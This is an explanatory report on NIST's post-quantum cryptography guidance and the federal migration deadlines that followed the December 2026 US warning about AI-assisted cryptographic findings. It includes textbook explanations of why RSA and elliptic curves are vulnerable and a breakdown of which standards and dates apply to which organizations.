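# NIST's guidance on moving to post-quantum cryptography after the US warning of December 2026

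## The warning of December 2026 and the concepts behind it

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a family of public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over an open network, and lets anyone check who signed a piece of data. Most deployed systems still rely on two older kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the country's civilian standards for cryptography. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and government agencies and companies have been moving to them since, on schedules that run into the 2030s. In early December 2026 the US government asked them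 to move faster, giving the new reason that AI companies had made discoveries that affected cryptography already in use.

### The sequence of events

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, sent several cryptographers a collection of mathematical results about lattices, the structures on which two of NIST's three new standards rest. Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publishing them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, a report for the news site The Record. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the day Anthropic published the results. The group judged that the new attack would need far too many computing resources to compromise the standards, and it advised everyone to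 continue the transition.

The same day, the technology publication The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), a blogger's timeline of the week, quotes the report. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The fields he warned about included lattice problems, integer factorization, which underlies RSA, and discrete logarithms, which underlie elliptic-curve cryptography.

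On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and advises industry, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The NSA separately urged the owners and suppliers of classified and military systems to speed up at once, and attached a technical advisory. NIST followed with a short statement late on 3 December, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence updated the FAQ for its migration project on 4 December.

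### What the agencies disclosed

Most of the joint statement, which the NSA and CISA both posted, concerns American leadership in AI and the government's work with industry. In one sentence, the agencies reported that AI companies in the United States had told them of findings that weaken "some cryptography currently in use". In another, they gave their current assessment, formed in consultation with the companies, that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies write "SI" for AI, short for Super Intelligence, the administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

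The agencies did not name an algorithm or a company. They also did not explain whether an attacker would need a quantum computer or only a great many ordinary ones, or how much cheaper an attack had become. Even their reassurance is open to interpretation. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, gave an outsider's reading in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He observed that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if the attack already worked but only a few organizations could pay for it.

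It is not known whether the agencies had Anthropic's lattice results in mind. Matishak and Martin could not establish this, though they noticed that the NSA spoke of "companies" in the plural and left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) treats the published lattice work and the private disclosures as two separate matters that the public has confused. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register by Connor Jones that UK officials had confirmed "a previously undisclosed discovery" affecting cryptography in use. This supports Soghoian's view, since Anthropic's results had by then been public for three days. It would also be odd to respond to a practical weakness in lattices by hurrying everyone onto lattice-based algorithms. A separate,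 unpublished finding is therefore the likelier explanation, but no US agency has confirmed one.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in the United Kingdom and Australia joined the US in urging faster adoption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement late on 2 December. According to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), they wrote that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and were helping organizations to carry it out. On social media, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been "briefed on something", called it a big deal, and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

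Others urged calm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still move quickly. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, complained that people were reading too much into the advisories. In Soghoian's summary, Joyce sees a strategic priority but not a tactical emergency. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to bring their schedules forward. For most users, though, he recommended "a measured approach", in a statement quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

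Soghoian worries about moving too fast. He compares the likely result to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and points out that a rushed change can take important systems down. That argument holds whatever the discovery turns out to be. The claim that nothing is broken is weaker, because most of those making it have seen only the public texts, and Soghoian understands that the people who know more have had to promise secrecy. Both the calm and the alarmed commentators advise migrating, but they disagree about whether to interrupt other work for it.

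### Keys and signatures in an everyday connection

Two protections are at stake when someone opens a bank's website. Before any page appears, the browser and the bank's server must share a secret that nobody on the network between them can learn, and the browser must verify that it is connected to the bank.

Key establishment lets a browser and a server agree on a shared secret even if someone is eavesdropping. In the elliptic-curve version, both start from a public point *G* on a curve, which they can "add" to itself any number of times by a fixed rule. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the point *aG*, which is *G* added to itself *a* times. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, and both arrive at the same point, *abG*. An eavesdropper sees *G*, *aG* and *bG*, but every known general method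 of finding *abG* from these requires working out *a* or *b*. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers cannot solve at the key sizes in use.

Digital signatures solve the problem of identity. The bank's server signs the messages of this connection with the bank's private key. The browser checks the signature with the bank's public key, which arrives in a certificate. Anyone could make a certificate with the bank's name on it, so the certificate is itself signed by a certification authority (CA), a company that browser makers trust to verify the owners of websites. The browser therefore checks a short chain of signatures that ends in a key it already trusts. An attacker who could forge any signature in the chain could make a false site pass for the bank.

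Once both steps succeed, the two sides turn their shared secret into keys for a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The cipher is usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). AES is fast, so it encrypts most of the data, including the account balance, the password and the page itself. Messaging apps, software updates and connections between offices divide the work in the same way.

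### Why RSA and elliptic curves fall to a quantum computer and AES does not

An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two primes that the owner keeps secret. Anyone who can factor *N* can compute the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor *N* by turning the problem into a search for a repeating pattern.

For example, when *N* = 15, successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 after division by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7 to the power 2 leaves remainder 4. Subtracting 1 from 4 gives 3 and adding 1 gives 5, which are the prime factors of 15. Some starting numbers yield no factor, in which case one tries another. When *N* has 2,048 bits, an ordinary computer has no practical way to find the period. A quantum computer can process a superposition of a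 vast number of exponents together and then use interference to cancel the wrong answers, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the period.

Elliptic curves have a similar hidden pattern. Suppose the attacker has intercepted *Q* = *aG* and computes *xG* + *yQ* for many pairs of numbers *x* and *y*. Raising *x* by *a* while lowering *y* by 1 leaves the result unchanged, because it adds *aG* and subtracts *Q*, which are equal. Shor's method finds that repetition, which reveals the secret *a*. Longer keys help very little, since the quantum computer's work grows only moderately with key length. The obstacle is engineering, as nobody has publicly shown a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one large and reliable enough to run the attack on keys of the size in use.

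AES offers no comparable pattern. It has no public key from which an attacker could calculate the secret one, and the general attack is to try keys until one works. A quantum algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 reduces the effort of such a search to about its square root. For a 256-bit key, 2^256 trials shrink to about 2^128 quantum steps, which is still far too many to carry out. A 128-bit key leaves about 2^64 steps, and these have to run largely one after another, so a hundred quantum computers sharing the search would finish only ten times sooner than one. The migration therefore replaces public-key algorithms and keeps AES.

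### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who obtains an AES key can read the encrypted data without breaking AES. Someone who taps a cable today can store a whole connection, including the points *aG* and *bG* exchanged at the start and the AES-encrypted pages that followed. Years later, that person could use a quantum computer to calculate *a*, derive the AES key just as the browser did, and decrypt the pages. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Moving to new algorithms doesn't protect traffic recorded before the move.

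The NSA warned in 2023 that the practice could be particularly damaging to information that must stay secret for a long time. In its release of 2 December 2026, it described the collection as already under way. An organization's exposure depends on how long its data must stay secret. A medical file that crosses the network in 2026 and must stay private for twenty years needs a key establishment method that will hold until 2046. In Paoletto's Newsweek article, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, calls the practice a real issue for long-term encryption but much less of one for short-lived steps such as signing in to a bank.

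Signatures differ because a forger must be able to forge them while somebody still relies on the key. Breaking the bank's 2026 key in 2040 would not let anyone impersonate the bank in 2026. A later break would still matter for keys that stay in service for decades, such as one that a manufacturer builds into a machine to check its software updates. Because forgery has this time limit, many migration plans put key establishment ahead of signatures. That ordering assumes, however, that the attack lies in the future and needs a quantum computer.

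### Guesses about the undisclosed discovery

Valsorda doubts that assumption. He notes that the government's texts contain no news of progress in building quantum computers, and argues that a better quantum algorithm would be no significant threat without a machine to run it on. He therefore concludes that the AI companies found a classical attack, one that runs on ordinary computers. In its advisory, the NSA asked operators to search for algorithms including the 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519, which are among the most widely used, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. From this he infers that the 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, signatures need replacing now as well, since a forger would not have to wait for new hardware.

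There is a good objection to the inference from the list. Hurst (2026) argues in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would have appeared in the advisory with or without a new attack. According to int08h, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly pointed out that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite a decade ago. These objections do not affect the argument about the missing quantum hardware, but that argument concerns the kind of attack and cannot identify the algorithm.

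Later second-hand reports are consistent with Valsorda's view. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier at first found the warning surprising. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details. He also noted that cryptographers use "broken" in a specialized sense.

Anyone deciding how fast to act should know that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if the work remains enormous. They count the work in bits, and each extra bit doubles it. The best publicly known attack on an *N*-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^(*N*/2) steps, so a 256-bit curve such as P-256 offers 128 bits of security. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that a new algorithm needs only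 about 2^(*N*/3) steps. That would leave P-256 with about 85 bits and P-384 with the 128 bits once expected of P-256. The work of attacking P-256 would shrink by a factor of several trillion. John D. Cook, an applied mathematician, roughly estimates that breaking one key would still take enough energy to boil a lake and would cost perhaps $100 million, within a range of $10 million to $1 billion.

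If the rumour is true, a foreign intelligence service might pay for a few very valuable keys, but nobody would spend that money on an ordinary shopper's connection. This would fit the agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" fairly well. But no public paper supports the figure, and an organization should not base a plan on it. Hurst draws a sounder practical conclusion, that the migration can speed up before the dispute about the curves is settled.

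### Who may tell whom what to do

The agencies that spoke in December have different powers, and much of the confusion about what is mandatory comes from treating their statements as equally binding. NIST writes standards but does not enforce them. Federal law requires agencies to follow its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) except in national security systems, so in practice the requirement applies mainly to the civilian side of government. The orders to migrate come from the White House. The president signed an executive order on the migration in June 2026, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and operations, turned it into instructions. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs agencies to prioritize critical systems and draw up plans, and expressly exempts national security systems. CISA can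 issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it can generally only advise private companies on a matter like this.

National security systems, those used for intelligence, military or classified work, fall under the NSA's authority. According to the law firm Wiley's article *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, published on Wiley Connect, an interagency committee sets the policy for these systems, and the NSA's list of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, supplies the technical requirements. The list includes NIST's algorithms, but the NSA permits fewer options than NIST and sets its own dates. The NSA's urgent call of 2 December was for these systems and their suppliers. Other organizations, such as hospitals and retailers, may learn from it but have no duty to follow it.

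Many private organizations adopt the standards by choice, because their software suppliers do. A contract or a sector regulator can also make them compulsory. The pressure from contracts is likely to grow. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA and a G7 cybersecurity working group have warned that organizations that move late could lose access to some public procurement. One company can face different rules for different parts of its business. A manufacturer that sells radios to the army must meet the NSA's requirements for those radios and may have to use NIST-approved cryptography in a service for a civilian agency, while neither requirement applies to its own online shop.

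Even the online shop has a deadline, though. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. A site whose certificate depends on such a key will need a replacement from an authority that uses a different kind of key, or its visitors will see a full-page warning. Google cited "increased urgency" and did not claim that anyone had broken P-256.

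## What NIST published, and what status it has

Neither NIST's statement of 3 December nor the FAQ it updated the next day changed a standard or created a requirement. An organization planning its migration will also need NIST's older documents, which range from mandatory standards to drafts that NIST has stopped working on. NIST's web pages often list these together, so readers can easily mistake a draft for a settled rule.

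### The statement of 3 December

NIST (2026) posted its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* at 5:33 p.m. Eastern time. NIST said that reports from Anthropic and the NSA had shown how much organizations need the best cryptography available. It also said that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards".

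NIST then asked the public and private sectors to do two things "with both urgency and care". Organizations should aggressively accelerate their planned transition, prioritizing high-risk and critical systems. NIST and the cryptography community should re-evaluate how long they expect quantum-vulnerable algorithms, such as RSA and elliptic curves, to remain adequate. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST also said it was assessing its current standards for those algorithms and would soon release a more aggressive timeline for withdrawing them.

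NIST's reassurance is limited in scope. Soghoian takes it to refer to Anthropic's published work on lattices, and points out that NIST did not mention the findings that AI companies had disclosed privately. NIST also gave no reasons for its confidence, so readers have to rely on outside cryptographers such as CIRG, who judged that the new attack requires far too much computation to threaten the standards. Schneier's first reaction to the warning explains why people wanted reassurance. He expected the post-quantum algorithms to be more vulnerable to analysis by AI than the old ones, because they are relatively new and cryptographers have studied them less.

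NIST cited the "ever more capable analytic tools" that AI provides as its reason for reviewing the older algorithms. Its migration project had presented a large quantum computer as the danger, so the label "quantum-vulnerable" no longer identifies the kind of attack NIST has in mind. The remedy is the same either way, but the time available may differ. Until NIST publishes the new timeline, it is safest to treat its existing dates as the latest it is likely to allow. A plan that finishes just before one of them leaves no room for the revision NIST has promised.

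### The FAQ and the project behind it

Soghoian found that NIST had not linked the statement from its home page or its news pages. NIST did link to it twice from its *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The FAQ is supplementary material for the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography project, run by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a laboratory where the agency works with companies on practical security problems. The project aims to reduce the time it takes to replace quantum-vulnerable algorithms, according to its home page, NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In an annual report for fiscal year 2025, NIST counted more than 50 participating organizations.

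The project has two workstreams. The discovery workstream demonstrates tools that find quantum-vulnerable algorithms in software under development, in network services, and on servers and users' machines. Its members also study how an inventory of these algorithms can help an organization decide what to replace first. The interoperability workstream checks that different companies' versions of the new algorithms work together, and measures how fast they run. Two products can follow the same standard and still fail to connect, for instance because they package a key differently. The participants hope that finding such faults in a laboratory will spare each organization some of the same testing. NIST's names for the workstreams vary from page to page, and its FAQ uses "Cryptographic Visibility and Risk Management" and "Interoperability and Benchmarking".

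*Mappings of Migration to PQC Project Capabilities to NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of what the laboratory had achieved. Participants' servers had communicated successfully over test versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The team had also recorded the highest rate at which its test systems could open TLS connections. The tests took place in a controlled environment and involved no cryptographic systems in operational use. A software company can use the results to check that its product works with a competitor's, but the tests did not measure how long a hospital would take to replace the cryptography in its scanners.

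NIST groups the FAQ's questions into six phases: awareness and preparation, discovery and inventory, risk assessment and planning, migration execution, migration testing, and validation and monitoring. This sequence works better as a reading order than as a project plan, because the questions about which standards apply and where to find officially tested products come last, under validation, and a buyer needs those answers before signing a contract.

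The FAQ's introduction is also vague about who has to act. NIST mentions a request that every user of public-key cryptography prepare for a quantum computer able to break it, but does not say who made the request. For most private organizations, the request is only advice.

### What NIST explains and what it leaves to others

Of the topics NIST explains itself, it covers cryptographic inventories most fully. It lists eleven kinds of information that an inventory may contain and describes in detail how to extract some of them from system logs. It also explains in a few paragraphs how its laboratories and test systems check products.

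NIST reports that some people expect a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2030, many think one could become feasible within 15 to 20 years, and others expect to wait 30 years or more. It does not say who made these estimates, though it links to three assessments, including one by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The range can support the case for starting early but is too wide to set a deadline. The estimates also do not apply to an attack that runs on ordinary computers, which is what several of the outside experts suspect the AI companies found.

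NIST itself writes almost nothing on risk assessment and planning. Of the 27 resources it lists in that part of the FAQ, 15 come from companies and only one, the report on NIST's own transition schedule, comes from NIST. Under a question about the executive order of June 2026, for example, NIST lists seven articles, all from companies that sell security products or network services. Such articles can be accurate but still dwell on the requirements that the seller's product meets. To find out what the order requires, it is better to read the order and the OMB memorandum, which NIST lists in the FAQ's timeline of government policy.

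The other resources in the planning part are a better place to begin. They include a migration handbook by the Dutch intelligence service and two Dutch research institutes, a Canadian guide to best practices, and an Australian government list of questions for suppliers. The Dutch and Canadian texts date from 2024, so their methods are more likely to still apply than their estimates of how much time remains.

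The part on execution also consists mainly of links. Some lead to neutral sources, such as an introduction for engineers by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and British guidance on TLS from October 2026. Others lead to company announcements that their products support the new algorithms. NIST names five makers of hardware security modules, the devices that generate and protect an organization's most important keys, and notes that the list is not exhaustive. The paper on the project by Newhouse and colleagues includes NIST's usual notice that identifying a commercial product does not imply recommending it, and it is reasonable to assume the same of the FAQ. NIST also invites the public to submit questions and answers through a form, which may partly explain the mix of neutral and commercial sources.

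The FAQ contains some date errors. NIST dates a consultation by FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, to October and November 2027 but describes the comment period as already over, so the year is presumably 2026. Next to links about the December warning, NIST lists a radio interview about preparing for AI that can crack encryption and dates it 4 December 2025, which looks a year too early. These errors do little harm in themselves, but dates from the FAQ are worth checking in the original documents before they go into a contract or project plan.

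### The entries on AI and on vendors' plans

Three questions in the FAQ concern AI, and NIST answers all of them with links. The question about where to learn about AI's effect on cryptography has links to NIST's own statement, the CIRG assessment, the radio interview and a news article of 1 December entitled "Anthropic's bombshell cryptography breakthrough is kind of fine, actually". NIST answers "Can AI break encryption?" with a link to an article of 2 December whose title begins "Encryption Hasn't Failed". The question about which parts of a cryptographic system are under pressure from AI has a link to an article from September, written more than two months before the warning.

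The selection tends to be reassuring, which agrees with the outside assessment as far as Anthropic's published results go. But NIST does not say in its own words whether AI has weakened RSA or elliptic curves, which is what most people reading the FAQ in December would want to know.

NIST also asks whether vendors have changed their targets for becoming fully post-quantum, and links to pages from Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only the title of Cloudflare's page contains a year, 2027, when the company intends to be fully post-quantum. For an organization that depends on one of these suppliers, a changed target can matter more than anything NIST publishes, because the organization cannot switch on an algorithm that its supplier does not yet offer. But a date for a particular product is a better basis for a plan than an announcement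 of faster work.

The FAQ was changing quickly that week. The 3 December version already included the questions about AI. It also included questions about a US mandate, a US advisory and the industry's joint statement, which NIST had removed by 4 December. The timeline of government policy in the later version ends in October 2026, so it omits the NSA's advisory and the agencies' joint statement. Anyone who cites the FAQ in an internal policy should record the date and keep a copy.

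### From binding standards to abandoned drafts

The three post-quantum standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205, have the most force of these documents and bind civilian federal agencies. NIST's overview, *Post-quantum cryptography*, describes them as ready to implement now. They reach other organizations indirectly, as the IETF builds the algorithms into protocols such as TLS and companies build those protocols into products. Each standard defines an algorithm precisely enough for a programmer to implement it, but doesn't help an organization find its old algorithms or decide what to replace first.

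*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST Internal Report (IR) 8547, covers the withdrawal of the old algorithms. It identifies the quantum-vulnerable standards and their replacements. NIST's review board approved the final version on 21 October 2026. In a release six days later, NIST (2026) said that the report set out timelines for federal agencies and could also serve technology providers and organizations drawing up their own plans.

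IR 8547 describes NIST's approach and is not a standard. Moody and colleagues state that where the report refers to NIST publications still in preparation, current requirements stay in force until those publications are complete. A federal agency therefore has to check both the current rule and the date on which NIST intends to change it. Since NIST promised a faster timeline five weeks after releasing the report, the report's list of algorithms and replacements is likely to stay current longer than its dates.

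NIST's cybersecurity white papers (CSWPs) offer advice and impose no requirements. NIST (2025) published the final version of CSWP 39, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, on 19 December 2025. The paper is about building systems whose algorithms can be replaced, and participants in the migration project contributed to it.

CSWP 48, by Newhouse and colleagues, has a lower status because it came out as an initial public draft in September 2025. Comments closed on 20 October 2025, and in August 2026 the NCCoE still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's FAQ nevertheless names it alongside CSWP 39 as one of two white papers NIST has published.

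The draft is useful mainly to people who must justify a budget. It links the project's tools to two documents that many security departments already use: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that a security program should achieve, and Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It classifies each link by how closely the two sides depend on each other. For example, one result in the Framework is that an organization maintains an inventory of its hardware. The draft classifies sensors that scan for cryptography as preceding that result, because the data has to come first, and tools that compile the findings as integral to it. A security manager can use such a link to argue that a scanner bought for the migration will also help to meet an existing requirement.

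The comparison also shows which controls should be in place before the tools can be trusted. It omits many objectives that concern an organization's daily operations because the project ran only in a laboratory.

Three preliminary drafts that the NCCoE published before 2024 have the lowest status. They cover preparing for the migration, discovering cryptography and testing draft standards. NIST states in the FAQ that it has no current plan to revise or finish them, and the NCCoE intends to cover their topics in shorter papers instead. Readers may still find the drafts through search engines or consultants' slides. The one on testing needs particular care because it predates the final algorithms of August 2024.

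The FAQ has no binding force either, but it is more current than the drafts and easier to use than the standards. Which document to open depends on the question:

| Question | Where to look | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly must a product implement? | FIPS 203, 204 and 205 | Final; mandatory for federal systems outside national security |
| Which old algorithms will NIST withdraw, and when? | IR 8547, by Moody and colleagues | Final; NIST has promised faster dates |
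| Has NIST changed its position since the warning? | The statement of 3 December, by NIST | Announcement; changes no standard |
| How can a system be built so that its algorithms are replaceable? | CSWP 39, by NIST | Final; advice |
| How does the migration fit existing security controls? | CSWP 48, by Newhouse and colleagues | Draft; advice |
| What belongs in an inventory, and which tools can help? | The FAQ, by NIST | Informal; changes without notice |

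## Which dates apply to which organization

News reports gave three different years for the US government's deadline. Otto wrote that the executive order of June 2026 moved it from 2035 to 2030. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gave it as 2031, and EconoTimes (2026) gave 2035 in its headline, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. Each year is correct for some systems and some uses of cryptography. An organization's dates depend on whose rules govern each system, how important the system is, and whether its cryptography establishes keys or signs data.

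### Civilian federal agencies

The president signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June 2026. Its deadlines apply to civilian systems that agencies have designated as high value assets or rated as high impact, broadly those whose failure or exposure would do the most harm. Agencies must move these systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The order sets no deadline for agencies' other systems, so Otto's summary is too broad.

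OMB supplied the missing date two days later in memorandum M-26-15. OMB told agencies to plan the work in five phases:

| Phase | Period | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment, planning and appointment of responsible officials |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Pilots and the first migrations of priority systems |
| 3 | 2028–2030 | Post-quantum key establishment on all priority systems |
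| 4 | 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the same systems |
| 5 | 2035 | Migration of the remaining systems |

OMB's priority list extends the president's to other systems with highly sensitive data and any that an agency considers especially exposed to quantum attack. OMB also wants all systems, including low-priority ones, to be cryptographically agile during phases 3 and 4. An agency may leave a low-priority system on RSA after 2030, but it should be able to replace RSA there without disruption. Making this possible on an old device with its algorithm fixed in hardware could take as much work as the migration itself. OMB tells agencies to identify systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and to prioritize replacing or retiring them.

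The 2035 date is more flexible than the earlier ones because OMB lets agencies take account of risk and of what suppliers offer by then. The OMB memorandum has five migration phases in its main text, but an appendix refers to "all three migration phases". Planning for all five is safer, since an agency that planned for only three would leave a gap.

Every agency had to submit a migration plan to OMB and the Office of the National Cyber Director within 120 days, by 22 October 2026. The plans had to align with NIST's IR 8547, but NIST did not publish the final version until 27 October. Agencies that met the deadline had only the 2024 draft to work from, and the final version reportedly gives different dates for deprecating the old algorithms. OMB expects agencies to improve their plans over time, so they can correct the dates without starting again.

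Agencies must also support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. This deadline comes almost a year before the one for key establishment because the usual way to add ML-KEM to a web connection depends on TLS 1.3. The browser's opening message includes public keys for both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM. If the server supports both, the two sides combine the resulting secrets to make their session keys. A server limited to TLS 1.2 can't do this until the agency upgrades it, and an agency that upgrades just before the deadline will still have most of the work left to do.

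Two deadlines for NIST and CISA may help organizations outside the government. NIST must start a trial migration of some of its own systems by 19 December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027, when many agencies will be running their own pilots. By 19 March 2027, CISA must publish the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. A company asking its suppliers for such lists could base its request on CISA's minimum contents so that suppliers don't have to answer the same question twice.

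The order's deadlines bind agencies, but they are subject to available funding, and nobody can enforce them in court. Experience suggests that some agencies will be late. Hurst recalls that OMB gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's address records. The agencies had guidance and a pilot, yet almost seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without those signatures. A supplier should be ready by the official date, but it may have to support the old algorithms for some agencies after that.

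### NIST's dates for RSA and elliptic curves

IR 8547 applies more widely than the White House deadlines, because many companies and foreign organizations follow NIST's standards by choice. NIST first deprecates an algorithm, which means an organization may still use it but has to accept the risk, and later disallows it, which means its use no longer complies with NIST's standards. In IR 8547, Moody and colleagues list the quantum-vulnerable signature algorithms and key-establishment schemes in separate tables, each with a matching table of replacements. RSA can be used for both signatures and key establishment, so its dates are in both tables of vulnerable algorithms.

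In its 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate only the quantum-vulnerable algorithms with 112 bits of security strength after 2030, and to disallow all quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035. Security strength here measures resistance to attacks by ordinary computers. RSA-2048 has a strength of about 112 bits, and RSA-3072 has about 128, the same as P-256. An organization could therefore avoid the deprecated stage by replacing RSA-2048 with RSA-3072.

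Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size. Maldonado (2026), in *NIST fija el calendario para jubilar la criptografía clásica*, also reports that both families are discouraged in 2031 and prohibited after 2035. These are secondary accounts, so a buyer whose contract depends on one key size should confirm the exact entry in NIST's tables.

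The change makes sense if the threat is a quantum computer, since a longer RSA key does little to slow Shor's algorithm. Longer keys can still help a great deal against an attack that runs on ordinary computers. NIST settled its dates before the December warning, and they are the same whether or not an organization has moved to longer keys.

The NIST and White House dates fit together awkwardly. During 2031, an agency may still sign data with RSA on a critical system and meet the White House deadline, although NIST will already have deprecated RSA. An agency that keeps a minor system on RSA until 2034 also follows OMB's schedule, but someone has to accept the risk of using RSA for three or four years. At the end of 2035, NIST becomes stricter than OMB because it intends to disallow the old algorithms, while OMB makes allowances where suppliers have not yet made the necessary products.

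The end of 2030 is the more useful of NIST's two dates for most planning. A system that still needs RSA after that will require a written justification, and NIST said on 3 December that it would bring its timeline forward.

### National security systems

For the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the most urgent date is 2027, which was set before the NSA's advisory of 2 December. From that year, all new commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, under a policy of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems that the NSA restated on 1 October 2026. By 2030, agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot support these algorithms.

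Otto gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, thirty days after the advisory, and writes that new acquisitions must "use" the algorithms. The NSA's wording is weaker. A radio with the new algorithms installed but not switched on would be capable of supporting them but would not be using them. A vendor with a delivery due in January should settle with the buyer whether the contract requires the equipment to use the algorithms or only to be capable of supporting them.

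CNSA 2.0 permits only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and Valsorda notes that it requires the largest version of each, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. A product that supports only the smaller versions may meet NIST's standards but not the NSA's requirement.

*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The policy begins with new purchases because military equipment can stay in use for decades.

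In *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Mark Dalton lists the advisory's six steps. Operators make an inventory, remove weaker options from their TLS settings, and set up new certification authorities. They then reissue certificates and sign software again, update firmware, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot fix, which they should monitor closely.

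Some settings can change in a day, but Dalton expects the whole list to take months or years. Some steps also have to happen in order, since a certificate authority must be set up before it can issue certificates. Dalton therefore reads "immediate" as an instruction to begin at once, with money and management attention, and warns that trying to finish at once would cause outages. This is the most sensible reading of the advisory, although it hardly justifies leaving a simple change to TLS settings until next year.

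For the inventory, the NSA asks operators to look in particular for algorithms outside CNSA 2.0 and its predecessor, CNSA 1.0. Its examples are:

- DSA, an old signature algorithm
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, when used for key establishment or for ECDSA signatures
- EdDSA, a family of signatures that includes the widely used Ed25519
- deprecated groups for Diffie-Hellman key establishment
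- pairing-based cryptography, which relies on elliptic curves with a special additional structure

An algorithm's appearance on this list does not prove that anyone has broken it. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so a sound alternative can be missing from its suites. Operators of national security systems still have to replace that alternative, because the rules depend on what the NSA has approved. A private company can instead treat the list as a guide to what it should be able to replace quickly.

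### The NSA's stopgap and NIST's deadlines

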